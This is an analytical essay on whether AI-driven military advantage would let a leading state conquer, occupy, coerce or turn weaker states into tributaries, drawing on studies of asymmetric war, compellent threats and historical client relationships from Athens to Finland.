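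A leader that only wants trade or minerals can often get them without taking over the government, as Britain did in China. The United States didn't annex Iraq or Afghanistan after defeating them. But governments did not always make the decision to conquer. Cortés sailed for Mexico against the orders of the governor of Cuba, who sent a force to arrest him; Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. Clive fought for the East India Company. The Spanish crown and the British state accepted these conquests once they saw how valuable they were. If AI makes conquest easy enough for a company or an ambitious general to attempt, a laggard would have to worry about more than the leader's official policy.

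## Holding conquered territory, and whether conquest pays

American forces took Baghdad in April 2003, three weeks after they invaded Iraq. About 140 American troops had died by 1 May, when President George W. Bush announced that major combat had ended. More than 4,000 died during the occupation, which lasted until 2011. An invader that has beaten the army still needs the people there to obey orders, pay taxes and go to work, and its opponents can hide among them. So even if AI allowed the leader to defeat any non-nuclear laggard in days, the leader might be unable to hold the country, or might lose more than it gained by holding it.

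### How often the strong lose

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, selected wars since 1800 between very unequal sides from the Correlates of War dataset, a standard list of wars. He measured a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and included the war if the result was still at least five times the weaker side's. He counted stalemates as losses for the strong side. In his 2005 book of the same title, the strong side won 71.5 percent of such wars between 1800 and 2003, but its share of wins fell in each half-century.

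| Period | Wars won by the strong side | Wars in which the sides fought in opposite ways |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–99 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–49 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–99 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

The last column comes from Arreguín-Toft's 2001 article, which covers slightly fewer wars, and reflects his explanation. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's army, as a conventional invasion or defence does. An indirect strategy aims to break the enemy's will. Guerrillas do this by avoiding pitched battles and wearing the invader down, and strong states do it by systematically attacking civilians, which Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism. When both sides use the same approach, nothing shields the weaker one and it loses quickly. When a conventional army chases guerrillas, the war drags on until the strong state's public or elite gives up. Wars in which both sides used the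 same approach lasted 2.7 years on average, and those with opposite approaches 4.9.

The strong side won 77 percent of the wars in which the approaches matched and 36 percent of the others. But Adrien Schu, in a 2013 review for the French Ministry of Defense, points out that the second figure is based on only 22 wars, compared with 151 for the first. The strong side won 8 of those 22, so judging two or three wars differently would change the percentage a lot. Souva (2007), another reviewer, notes that states do not choose strategies at random. A people that takes up guerrilla war may also have mountains, a foreign supplier or an enemy that is reluctant to kill civilians, and any of these could explain its success.

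Nor do the strategies explain much of the long decline in strong states' victories. Wars with opposite approaches became 16 percentage points more common, and the strong side was about 40 points less likely to win them. Together, these changes would lower the strong side's share of victories by 6 or 7 points, but it fell by 39. Schu found that strong states' share of victories also fell in wars with matching approaches, from 93 percent before 1850 to 68 percent after 1950. Arreguín-Toft concedes, as Schu notes, that the Vietnamese communists were losing militarily by 1969, after the Americans had turned to harsher methods, but the United States still withdrew.

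Arreguín-Toft's measure of power also leaves out technology, which makes the results harder to apply to a world divided by AI. By population and army size, China was far stronger than Britain in the First Opium War, unless Britain's Indian subjects are counted. Arreguín-Toft thinks the omission makes little difference to his results overall. But they show how often large states fail against small ones, and a laggard facing weapons it could neither buy nor copy might do much worse than those small states did.

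### Why occupiers began to lose

In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005. The incumbent, meaning the government or occupier facing the revolt, won 81 percent of the time before the First World War and 40 percent afterwards. Lyall and Wilson attribute the decline to motor vehicles. A nineteenth-century army on foot had to get food, shelter and directions from local people, and so learned who was who. A mechanised army brings its supplies from a distant base and has little contact with villagers. It cannot tell insurgents from their neighbours, so it punishes the wrong people and makes new enemies.

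Lyall and Wilson's statistics support this. Armies were more likely to lose if they were more mechanised, were foreign occupiers, or faced enemies with outside support. Rough terrain made no clear difference. Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division, with its many armoured vehicles, had more trouble than the 101st Airborne, which patrolled more on foot. The comparison is imperfect because the 4th's area included Saddam Hussein's home region.

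MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, argues that colonial wars changed in their politics but not in how they were fought. Nineteenth-century empires had governments willing to pay for their wars, rivals that seldom armed each other's rebels, many local collaborators, and the freedom to choose which peoples to fight. After the First World War, publics lost interest in colonies, and later the superpowers helped insurgents. Britain's wars against the Xhosa in southern Africa fit the earlier pattern. According to START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, the British bought off some clans, recruited soldiers and police from others, and faced the hostile ones without foreign interference.

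MacDonald found that colonial governments were significantly more likely to lose after 1918, and also in societies that had been more developed before colonisation. He also tested the effects of whether the empire was still growing and how many colonies the dominant power held. Both were in the expected direction but not significant in the full model. The dates cannot settle the dispute, because armies acquired trucks in roughly the same decades in which colonial rule lost its legitimacy.

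The explanations lead to different forecasts. If Lyall and Wilson are right, an occupier that patrols with robots could do even worse than one in armoured vehicles, unless its sensors can gather what soldiers used to learn by talking to people. If MacDonald is right, the leader's success would depend mostly on whether the near rival armed the resistance and whether local officials served the new government. Today's laggards are also much more developed than the societies that Europe colonised. In Arreguín-Toft's theory, guerrillas win by staying out of reach, so AI that could find them would force them into a conventional war, which they would lose.

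### Whether machines would remove the old obstacles

On the view most favorable to the occupier, AI solves both of the old problems of occupation. Robots patrol, so few soldiers die and voters at home stay calm. Cameras, phone records and drones identify the insurgents, so the occupier can arrest them without angering everyone else.

Andrew Mack's 1975 theory, which Arreguín-Toft builds on, gives some support to the argument about soldiers' deaths. Mack held that big nations lose small wars because their survival is not at stake and the public eventually tires of the losses. Robots would make an occupation easier to tolerate by reducing those losses. But low losses did not keep the United States in Afghanistan. Fewer than 25 American troops died there in each year from 2015 to 2020, yet the Trump administration agreed in February 2020 to withdraw, and the Biden administration completed the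 withdrawal in August 2021. The Afghan government collapsed before the last Americans left. An occupation also needs a purpose and, if the occupier ever wants to leave, a local government that can survive without it.

Insurgents are hard to identify because they are so few. Suppose that 30,000 of a country's 30 million people are insurgents, and that an AI system flags 99 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 29,700 insurgents and about 300,000 innocent people. An occupier that arrested them all would create the hostility that Lyall and Wilson describe. If the error rate for innocent people fell to 0.01 percent, the system would wrongly flag only about 3,000. Better AI could therefore greatly reduce wrongful arrests, but insurgents would also adapt by leaving their phones at home and using couriers.

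Recent evidence on whether advanced technology helps a state control territory is mixed. Israel had watched Gaza for years with drones, phone intercepts and a fence fitted with sensors when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, using cheap drones to knock out cameras and remote-controlled guns. In the war that followed, Israel used AI to help choose targets, and Gaza's health ministry counted more than 67,000 dead in two years. When a ceasefire began in October 2025, Hamas quickly reasserted control in areas that Israeli troops had left.

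China has had more success in Xinjiang. From about 2017 the government monitored residents with cameras, phone checks and a database, and detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims. The violent attacks of earlier years largely stopped. But the surveillance worked alongside tens of thousands of newly hired police, many of whom more capable AI might replace. China had also governed the region for decades, and no foreign power was arming its opponents.

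Drones can also help the defender. One Decision's *A Toll Without Precedent Since 1945* (2026) reports that Russia, with a much larger army and arms industry than Ukraine, gained less than 1.5 percent of Ukraine between the start of 2024 and June 2026. Ukraine makes its own drones and gets Western help, so this case is evidence about laggards that have a supplier. Drones also make it easier to hurt civilians. *Ukraine war*, by the conflict monitoring group ACLED, describes how Russia expanded its drone attacks on civilians as it built more drones.

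A ruthless occupier might not need to identify individual guerrillas. In the South African War of 1899–1902, the British answered Boer guerrilla tactics by burning farms and moving families into concentration camps. More than 20,000 Boer civilians died in the camps, and the Boers surrendered. Arreguín-Toft expects the strong side to win such wars because guerrillas cannot survive without civilian support. Soldiers sometimes refuse to commit atrocities, or tell journalists about them. Replacing soldiers with robots that follow every order would remove that check, and the population's safety would depend on the occupying government's restraint.

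### Whether conquest pays

An occupier may hold a country and still lose money on it. *Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman, 1996) studied occupations of industrial societies, among them Germany's in both world wars, Japan's empire and the Soviet Union's hold on Eastern Europe. Liberman concluded that a ruthless invader can profit, because it can repress opponents and compel the rest to cooperate. People in an industrial economy depend on wages, rations, railways and electricity, so whoever controls these can severely punish resistance. France's payments to Germany exceeded a third of French output in each year from 1941 to 1943.

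Stephen Brooks argued in 1999 that changes in production had since made advanced countries less rewarding to conquer. In a knowledge economy, much of the wealth comes from the skills of people who can emigrate or stop innovating. Companies spread production over many countries, so an invader captures only part of the production chain, and foreign investors leave. The tight political control that Liberman's conquerors used would also discourage the enterprise that made the country rich. A state that seized TSMC's factories in Taiwan, for example, would still need Dutch lithography machines, foreign chemicals and the company's engineers. However, Brooks's argument covers only advanced economies, and an invader can exploit an oil field or a copper mine without relying on anyone's creativity.

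Yet rich states seldom take even those, although many are within their reach. *Productive Pacifists* (2020), by Jonathan Markowitz and colleagues, links this to how states earn their income. According to PoliSciData's summary, conquest has become less profitable overall, but some states still have strong economic motives for it, and income from land distinguishes them from the rest. Higher productivity both lowers and raises the cost of conquest, because a rich economy needs fewer people to win a war but each of them could be earning more at home.

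Suppose mines would bring the leader $10 billion a year, and seizing and holding them would take 100,000 people who would otherwise produce $60,000 each a year. The occupation would cost $6 billion a year in lost output, so the leader would gain $4 billion a year.

| Change brought by AI | People needed | Output of each at home | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | $60,000 | $4 billion |
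| Civilian productivity triples | 100,000 | $180,000 | −$8 billion |
| Civilian productivity triples and the occupation needs a tenth of the people | 10,000 | $180,000 | $8.2 billion |

Since at least 1950, most investment in innovation has gone into civilian technology, which has pushed rich countries toward the second row of the table. If AI improved occupation faster than it improved the civilian economy, it would push the leader toward the third row. The table leaves out the cost of the robots, which could be doing useful work at home instead.

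Automation would also make occupiers less dependent on the people they conquer. The occupiers Liberman studied needed the inhabitants to work. When France and Belgium occupied Germany's Ruhr in 1923 to collect coal, German workers and officials refused to cooperate, and for months the occupiers got little. If robots could run the mines, a strike would not stop production. The occupier would lose its reason to keep the inhabitants fed and employed, and might prefer them gone. Britain wanted taxes from nineteenth-century India and ruled through the people who paid them. In the American South, where settlers wanted to farm the land themselves, the United States forced the Cherokee and their neighbours to leave in the 1830s, and thousands died on the way.

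Whether a leader would do the same depends partly on whether it could buy the minerals or find a substitute. Conquest becomes more tempting if the seller favours the near rival, or if the leader fears the supply will stop. Factories that build more factories could also make the leader's demand for land, energy and ore grow much faster than the laggards' willingness to sell.

### The norm against conquest

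Governments may also refrain from conquest because other states consider it illegitimate. *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine*, a 2022 commentary, traces this principle to the early twentieth century and says its clearest statement is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or independence. In the classic account, published in 2001, Mark Zacher attributed the decline of conquest after 1945 to what he called the territorial integrity norm, the rule that states should not use force to change the borders between them.

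Tanisha Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) also attributes the decline of conquest to the norm against it, but distinguishes taking territory from replacing a government. Fazal counts some occupations, including the American ones in Afghanistan and Iraq, as violent state deaths, although borders did not change. So the norm protects a laggard better against losing a province than against losing its government. Fazal also observes that Woodrow Wilson could easily champion the norm because the United States had finished taking Native American land and no longer wanted more. A leading state that needed land for its AI economy might support the norm less reliably.

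Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, concludes that states have been avoiding war rather than obeying the norm against conquest. With more complete data, he found that attempts to take whole countries became rare after 1945 but attempts to take small areas remained common. Before 1945, states often started a war and then occupied large territories. Since then they have more often used a fait accompli, seizing a small place and hoping that the state that held it will not fight for it. They increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison. Sometimes they misjudge the response, as Argentina did when it seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Britain sent a fleet.

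Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, extends the data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Many of the seizures had more to do with image, domestic politics or the ambitions of officers than with the land itself. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee 2022) also concludes that the material or ethnic value of the territory largely fails to explain them. AI could make seizing part of a country more attractive, because a leader with robotic mines might want a thinly populated, mineral-rich district and have no use for the rest. If fear of war is the main restraint, as Altman believes, that fear would weaken for a leader who could fight cheaply. Zacher's norm could outlast the change in technology, but only if enough states were still willing and able to punish violations.

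The war in Ukraine has tested both restraints. According to The Economist, no state made a large conquest between the late 1970s and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Russia then tried to take all of Ukraine in 2022. Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, May 27, 2026* (2026) calculates that by late May 2026 Russia had gained about 29,000 square miles, or 12 percent of the country, beyond what it held before the invasion. In October 2022, 143 states in the UN General Assembly voted to condemn Russia's annexations and five voted against. Western governments imposed sanctions and armed Ukraine, but did not send their armies.

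Russia's enormous losses may deter imitators more than the condemnation does, but a leader fighting with robots would not expect such losses. The terms of any settlement also matter. ACLED's *Exhausted Ukraine faces military and diplomatic pressure* describes pressure on Ukraine to give up the Donbas, and RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that international recognition of Russia's gains would tempt other powers to try the same. The United States had already recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020. In January 2025 Donald Trump, about to return to office, refused to rule out military force to acquire Greenland or the Panama Canal. A year later he said he would not use force to take Greenland but still wanted the United States to own it.

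## Coercion: what threats from a stronger state achieve

A state that decides conquest is not worthwhile can still use its army to make threats. Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence, partly because the compelling state has to make the first move. A state that gives in to a compellent threat also has to do something, such as withdraw its troops or hand over land, and everyone can see why, whereas a state that heeds a deterrent threat goes on as before and can pretend it never meant to attack.

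Threats meant to deter and threats meant to compel both work only if they come with a promise not to punish a target that complies. "One more step and I shoot" will not stop someone who expects to be shot anyway. Schelling noted that the promise is easier to believe in deterrence, because the threatening state is already holding back. A state that demands a mile of land has to persuade the target that it will not return for a second mile, and often only a long record of keeping its word can do that.

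In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that greater power makes a state's threats more believable and its promises less so. They tested this by asking a national sample of Americans about an imaginary confrontation with China. When China was stronger, respondents found its threats more credible and its promises less so. A record of restraint made the promises more credible. The respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about governments.

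Libya's experience would give a government good reason to doubt a stronger state's assurances. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 after the United States assured him that it would not seek to overthrow him. In 2011 American aircraft helped the rebels who overthrew him.

### How often threats succeed

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it refused. The change had to be material, so the dataset excludes Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning that American troops should stay out of North Korea, which they had not yet entered. It also excludes threats made during wars, threats against rebel groups, and cases in which a state seized something first and then told the owner to accept the loss. It counts a threat as successful if the target complied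 in full.

| Challenger | Threats | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| All challengers | 210 | 41.4% |
| Spent more than the target on its military | 163 | 36.2% |
| Spent less than the target on its military | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

The stronger side did worse on both measures. But the comparison treats a state that outspends its target by a tenth the same as one that outspends it a hundredfold. Weak states also choose their disputes carefully, as Turkey did in 1922 and 1923 when it tried to make British, French and Italian troops leave land that mattered far more to Turkey than to them. And a state can still get what it wanted by force after its threat fails. When Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1991, the United States and its allies drove it out.

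### Goliath's curse

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) offers an explanation based on reputation. A target that gives in shows the challenger that it yields under pressure, which gives the challenger reason to demand more. The target may therefore refuse a demand that it would accept if it expected no others, to show that it will resist pressure. The challenger could allow for this by demanding less or offering something in return. But Sechser argues that strong challengers tend to underestimate how much their targets care about reputation, and so offer too little. In later work he found that targets were more likely to resist challengers that were nearby, had attacked them before or could send forces far from home, all of which make another demand more likely.

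Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, adapts Fearon's bargaining model to show why strength can also make a challenger reckless. The target is either tough, meaning that war would cost it relatively little, or soft, meaning that war would cost it more, and the challenger does not know which. It can make a safe demand that even a tough target would accept, or a larger, risky one that only a soft target would accept. The risky demand pays if the probability that the target is tough is below

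(c_soft − c_tough) / (c_soft + c_challenger)

where each c is the cost of war to that state. As the challenger gets stronger, its own costs fall and the difference between the two targets' costs grows, so it gambles more often. The numbers below are invented, and assume a 40 percent chance that the target is tough.

| | Equal states | Stronger challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's chance of winning a war | 0.5 | 0.7 |
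| Cost of war to the challenger | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Cost of war to a tough target | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Cost of war to a soft target | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Safe demand | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Risky demand | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Average gain from the risky demand | 0.58 | 0.87 |

The equal state does better with the safe demand, so its threat succeeds. The stronger state does better with a riskier demand, and its threat fails four times in ten. It gains more on average than the equal state but also fights more wars.

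Suppose the stronger challenger may return with a second demand, over a stake that both sides value today at half the first. A soft target that gives in will face the larger demand next time, while one that fights can be mistaken for a tough one. The soft target will therefore accept a first demand of at most 0.925, compared with 1.00 if there were no second round.

This result does not extend to the widest gaps. If the leader would win 97 wars in 100, as in the earlier example, even a tough laggard would usually rather give up everything than fight, so a reputation for toughness gains it nothing. Goliath's curse therefore better describes a strong state facing one that can still hurt it than a state with AI-designed weapons facing one without them.

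In 1939 Finland could still inflict heavy losses on the Soviet Union. During the negotiations, Stalin's envoys pointed to islands on a map and asked whether Finland would give up one or another. The Finns saw that the envoys were testing their resolve and refused. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, but Finland ceded more land than Stalin had first demanded.

### Demands that a ruler cannot survive

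Haun (2015), in *Coercion, Survival, and War*, attributes weak states' resistance more to the current demand than to possible future ones. He examined thirty crises between the United States and much weaker states from 1950 to 2011. American leaders chose coercion in 23 of them, and it failed in about half of those 23. Haun argues that weak states resist when giving in would end their independence or remove their ruler from power, because no threat can make a government agree to its own destruction while it can still fight.

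In February 1991, just before the ground war over Kuwait, Saddam Hussein accepted a Soviet plan that gave his army 21 days to withdraw. President George H. W. Bush gave him 48 hours, which would have forced the army to abandon its heavy weapons. Saddam feared that such a humiliation would bring revolt at home, and Shia and Kurdish uprisings did follow his defeat. The White House had worried that he might comply and so keep his army. Haun notes that a strong state sometimes makes threats it expects to fail, either to fill the time while its troops deploy or to justify a war it has already chosen. Such cases lower the success rate of strong states without showing that they are bad at coercion.

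If Haun is right, a leading state will usually get what it demands when the weaker state's ruler can survive giving it up, but if Sechser is right, it may meet resistance even then. The events of 1938 to 1940 support Sechser. Czechoslovakia gave up its borderlands to Germany, which occupied the rest of the Czech lands within six months. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let in Soviet bases in the autumn of 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three within a year. Finland refused similar demands that autumn and remained independent.

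### Whether nuclear weapons help

In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann applied a stricter test to the same dataset, counting a threat as successful only if the target met every demand before the challenger used force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, and those without them 32 percent. Nuclear challengers succeeded only 16 percent of the time against targets without nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann found no nuclear advantage after controlling for the stakes, conventional strength and past conflict. They give three reasons for this: nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory or rescuing hostages, using them would turn other countries against the user, and a coercer's survival is seldom at stake.

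Some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases are weak tests. Six of the 41 failures they list are threats that South Africa made against its neighbours in 1981 and 1985, when its nuclear arsenal was a secret. In *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of their book, Kyle Beardsley questions who counts as the challenger. Sechser and Fuhrmann treat the United States as the challenger in the Cuban missile crisis, but the Soviet Union also won the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Beardsley also suspects that strong states fail more often because they demand more. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that nuclear challengers demanded territory or a change of leadership in 51 percent of their threats, compared with 72 percent for other challengers.

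Downes and Glaser (2024) object in *Compelling with the Bomb?* that most of these threats had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They find only ten cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use nuclear weapons. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threats to Japan in 1945 and over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. Ten cases are too few to settle much, and the nuclear record may be a poor guide to AI because a state could use AI-enabled force in small amounts without causing the outrage that a nuclear attack would.

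### Concessions that no dataset records

These figures leave out every state that gave in before anyone made an explicit threat. Suppose the leader wants something from a hundred laggards. Eighty hand it over after a hint, the other twenty hold out until they receive an ultimatum, and seven of those then comply. The leader gets its way 87 times, but a dataset of threats would include only 7 successes in 20, or 35 percent. Downes and Glaser add that states which care little about a dispute drop out early, so those that remain when threats become explicit tend to be determined. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this by also estimating which disputes lead to threats, and found much the same results, but a statistical correction can't replace a record of the quiet concessions.

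Panama made concessions of this kind in 2025, after Trump had refused to rule out taking its canal by force. He never set a deadline or issued an ultimatum. In February Panama announced it was leaving China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and in April it agreed to let American troops train at sites near the canal. It kept the canal. Sechser's rules would probably exclude the case, because Trump never tied an explicit threat to what Panama gave up.

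Nigeria also found something to offer. In November 2025 Trump threatened to send troops there "guns-a-blazing" over the killing of Christians. On 25 December, with the Nigerian government's approval, the United States instead bombed militants in the north-west who were the government's own enemies.

In July 2025 Israel used limited force to compel Syria to withdraw government troops from the southern city of Suwayda, where they were involved in fighting with the Druze minority. On 16 July it bombed the defence ministry in Damascus, and the troops withdrew within about a day. The demand concerned Syria's own territory, which Haun expects states to defend, but it did not require the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, to give up power or any legal claim to the city.

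The American threat to Iran failed. In March 2025 Trump wrote to the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to propose a nuclear deal, and said publicly that there would be bombing without one. The United States later demanded that Iran stop all uranium enrichment, and Iran refused. In April the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called for a deal on the Libyan model. This is unlikely to have reassured Iran's leaders, who knew that Gaddafi had given up his nuclear programme and was later overthrown and killed. Israel attacked in June, two days before the next round of talks, so even a sincere American promise would have given Iran little protection unless the United States could also restrain Israel. The war of February 2026 also began during talks, and Khamenei died on its first day. His son Mojtaba succeeded him, and Iran kept fighting.

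In Venezuela, one American threat failed and another succeeded within weeks. The United States assembled a fleet in the Caribbean in 2025, and in a telephone call that November Trump reportedly told President Nicolás Maduro to leave the country. Maduro stayed. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized him in Caracas, without losing a soldier, and flew him to New York to stand trial. Trump then warned Maduro's deputy and successor, Delcy Rodríguez, that she would fare even worse than Maduro if she did not do what was right. By the end of the month her government had freed some political prisoners, agreed to let the United States sell Venezuelan oil, and opened the oil industry wider to private companies. The two demands differed in the way Haun would expect, since complying would have ended Maduro's rule but allowed Rodríguez to stay in office. Rodríguez had also just seen American forces capture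 Maduro.

### What AI would change

AI could make force much cheaper, and scholars disagree about whether cheaper force makes threats more or less credible. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued in *Cheap Threats* (2016) that drones, contractors and borrowed money had made American threats so cheap that they no longer proved the country's determination. She found that American threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, replies that these figures rest on 19 cases, and that reclassifying three doubtful ones cuts the Cold War rate to 27 percent. He also asks why anyone would doubt a threat that costs little to carry out. In his view, the problem was that force was still too costly for the United States. In 2011 Gaddafi knew that the United States would bomb Libya but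 not send ground troops, because President Obama had said so.

If robots could carry out both the attack and the occupation, targets would have less reason to doubt the leader's threats but more reason to doubt its promises, since it could easily come back.

Deniable harm, such as an AI-run cyberattack on a power grid, can't coerce a state unless its government knows who is responsible and how to make the harm stop. The leading state could tell that government in private. The target's ruler might find it easier to give in if the public never learned of the demand, but the leading state could also break a secret promise more easily, because no other state would know about it. After a deal, the target might suspect the leading state whenever the power failed.

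With better surveillance and small drones, the leader could threaten a ruler personally and spare the population. Such a threat is believable because the leader would lose little by carrying it out. It should work best for demands like those made of Rodríguez. It helps less when the demand is to give up power, since a ruler who expects prison or death afterwards gains little by agreeing. Killing the ruler also removes the person who could have ordered the country to comply, and the successor may fight on, as in Iran.

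AI might also help the leader predict how much a target would concede. In Sechser's game, threats fail only because the challenger cannot tell a tough target from a soft one. A system that read a government's messages and predicted its cabinet's decisions could remove much of that uncertainty. The stronger challenger in the example would then take 0.85 from a tough target and everything from a soft one, without a war. A soft target could no longer bluff. But knowing the target better would not make the leader's promises more believable, and a laggard that expected a second demand might still fight over the first.

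## Tributary and client relationships

When a stronger state keeps making demands and a weaker one keeps meeting them, the two may settle on standing terms. The weaker state, or client, gives deference, payment or political alignment. The stronger state, or patron, gives protection and trade, and leaves the client to govern itself. This differs from an alliance, in which each member promises help and neither claims a general say over the other's foreign policy. It also differs from coercion, which wins one concession at a time, and from annexation, which abolishes the weaker state's government.

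An alliance can become a tributary relationship without any formal announcement. In 478 BC Athens and other Greek cities formed a league against Persia. Members gave either ships or silver, and most came to prefer giving silver, which paid for Athenian ships and left the other cities without fleets. When Naxos tried to leave around 470 BC, Athens besieged it and forced it back in. In 425 BC Athens more than doubled the payments, and by then few members could have resisted.

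### China and its neighbours

Korea and Vietnam sent missions to the emperor of China from the fourteenth century to the nineteenth, as Japan did for a time. The political scientist David Kang, summarising his 2010 book in the Association for Asian Studies' *East Asian International Relations*, describes two main practices. In investiture, the emperor formally recognised a neighbouring ruler. On tribute missions, diplomats and scholars travelled to Beijing to exchange symbolic gifts and discuss important matters. The smaller states accepted a lower rank but were otherwise largely free to act as they chose.

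Kang claims that this accepted hierarchy kept a long peace among the "Sinicised" states, which had adopted Chinese writing and much of Chinese government. By his count, the only war between China, Japan and Korea in more than six centuries began when Japan invaded Korea in 1592. These states had the means to fight, since Japan sent more than 160,000 troops that year. Over the same period, China often fought the nomads to its north and west, who rejected Confucian ideas. Kang takes this contrast as evidence that shared beliefs mattered, because China was stronger than most of these neighbours but fought mainly those who did not share its culture.

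Hui (2023), in *'Getting Asia right'*, disputes Kang's count. The period Kang studies, from 1368 to 1841, is nearly five centuries, not six. He lists two wars between Sinicised states, the Japanese invasion and a Chinese invasion of Vietnam. He leaves out the Manchu invasions of Korea in 1627 and 1637 because the Manchus were nomads, yet he treats the Qing dynasty, which they founded, as the head of the Confucian order. He also omits the Qing expedition to Vietnam in 1788. Adding these makes five wars in 474 years, which is still very few by European standards, though the cause of this peace is less certain.

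The political scientist Yuan-kang Wang thinks the cause was power. *Explaining the Tribute System* (Wang 2016) covers the tenth to the thirteenth centuries, when China had rivals of its own size. The Song dynasty and the Liao empire to its north were about equally strong and treated each other as equals. After 1127 the Song were weaker than the Jin, who had replaced the Liao, and the Song emperor became a Jin vassal. So rank followed strength even when the weaker side was Chinese. But Wang's cases predate Kang's period, so they cannot show what kept the peace after 1368.

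In *The Tenacious Tributary System* (2015), the historian Peter Perdue doubts that there was a system at all. He finds a mixture of trade, force, diplomacy and ritual, with each neighbour interpreting the rituals in its own way. Hui gives the example of Vietnamese monarchs, who called themselves kings when writing to Beijing and emperors at home. Hui also notes that Korea formally adopted its policy of "serving the great" on hearing that China had invaded Vietnam. The Korean king told his officials to serve the Ming dynasty faithfully and also to strengthen the fortresses.

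That invasion is the hardest case for Kang's argument. Vietnam was a Confucian state, and the first Ming emperor had promised not to interfere in its internal affairs if it accepted tributary status. After a usurper took the Vietnamese throne, a later Ming emperor invaded in 1406 and annexed the country the next year. Guerrillas under Le Loi wore the Chinese down until they withdrew their 86,000 troops. Le Loi then sent a tribute mission, and the Ming took his submission at face value.

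Hui (2017) concludes in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective* that China left Vietnam and Korea alone because conquering them had repeatedly taken too many resources. She contrasts them with Yunnan, now a province in south-west China, which resisted less effectively. The Ming at first ruled Yunnan through native chiefs, then gradually replaced them with officials and moved in settlers until the newcomers outnumbered the original population.

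Korea also kept sending tribute to the Qing, whom Koreans regarded as barbarians, so admiration for the patron cannot have been necessary. But the rituals probably made peace easier to accept once resistance had made conquest not worth the effort. Le Loi had beaten the Ming, and by paying tribute he let them stop fighting without admitting defeat.

Chinese demands varied a great deal. The Ming at times required Korea to send people as well as goods. In 1637 the Manchus took two Korean princes hostage, demanded troops and supplies, and forbade Korea to build fortifications. Korea's tributary relationship with the Ming and Qing lasted about five centuries. In the 1880s China tried to tighten its control over Korea, but Japan defeated China in 1895 and made it recognise Korean independence. Japan annexed Korea in 1910. France had already taken Vietnam.

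### The Indian princes

Richard Wellesley, who became the East India Company's governor-general in 1798, built much of British power in India through treaties called subsidiary alliances. He made the first with the Nizam, the ruler of Hyderabad, who agreed to dismiss his French-officered troops and pay for a Company force stationed in his state. Under a second treaty in 1800, the Company promised to defend the Nizam, and he gave up the right to negotiate with other powers on his own. The arrangement shut out rival patrons and made the client pay for an army that could depose him.

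The Company demanded more from its client states over time. In 1800 the Nizam handed over territory in place of cash. In 1853, when a later Nizam had fallen behind on payments for another British-officered force, the British took over the administration of Berar, one of his richest provinces. Awadh, in northern India, gave up about half its land in 1801, and the Company annexed the rest in 1856 on the ground that its ruler governed badly. The Company also annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, because it refused to recognise adopted sons.

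Awadh became a centre of the great rebellion of 1857, while most of the large princely states stayed loyal or neutral. The British concluded that princes were more useful as clients than as former rulers. In 1858 Queen Victoria announced that she wanted no more territory in India, and her government soon recognised adopted heirs. It still deposed rulers it disliked, but more than 500 princely states, covering about two fifths of India, lasted until 1947, when Britain left and its treaty obligations ended. Nearly all the princes joined India or Pakistan. Hyderabad held out, and the Indian army took it in September 1948, 150 years after its first treaty with Wellesley.

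### Finland and the Soviet Union

Finland made peace with the Soviet Union in 1944, after losing a second war to it. It gave up territory, agreed to pay reparations, and leased the Soviets a naval base at Porkkala, near Helsinki. In a 1948 treaty, Finland promised to fight if Germany or a German ally attacked the Soviet Union through Finnish territory, with Soviet help if necessary. Finland kept its elected parliament, its army and its market economy. In return, it stayed out of Western alliances, turned down American Marshall Plan aid, and avoided criticising Moscow. West German politicians and writers later used the word "Finlandisation" to warn against their own country ending up in the same position.

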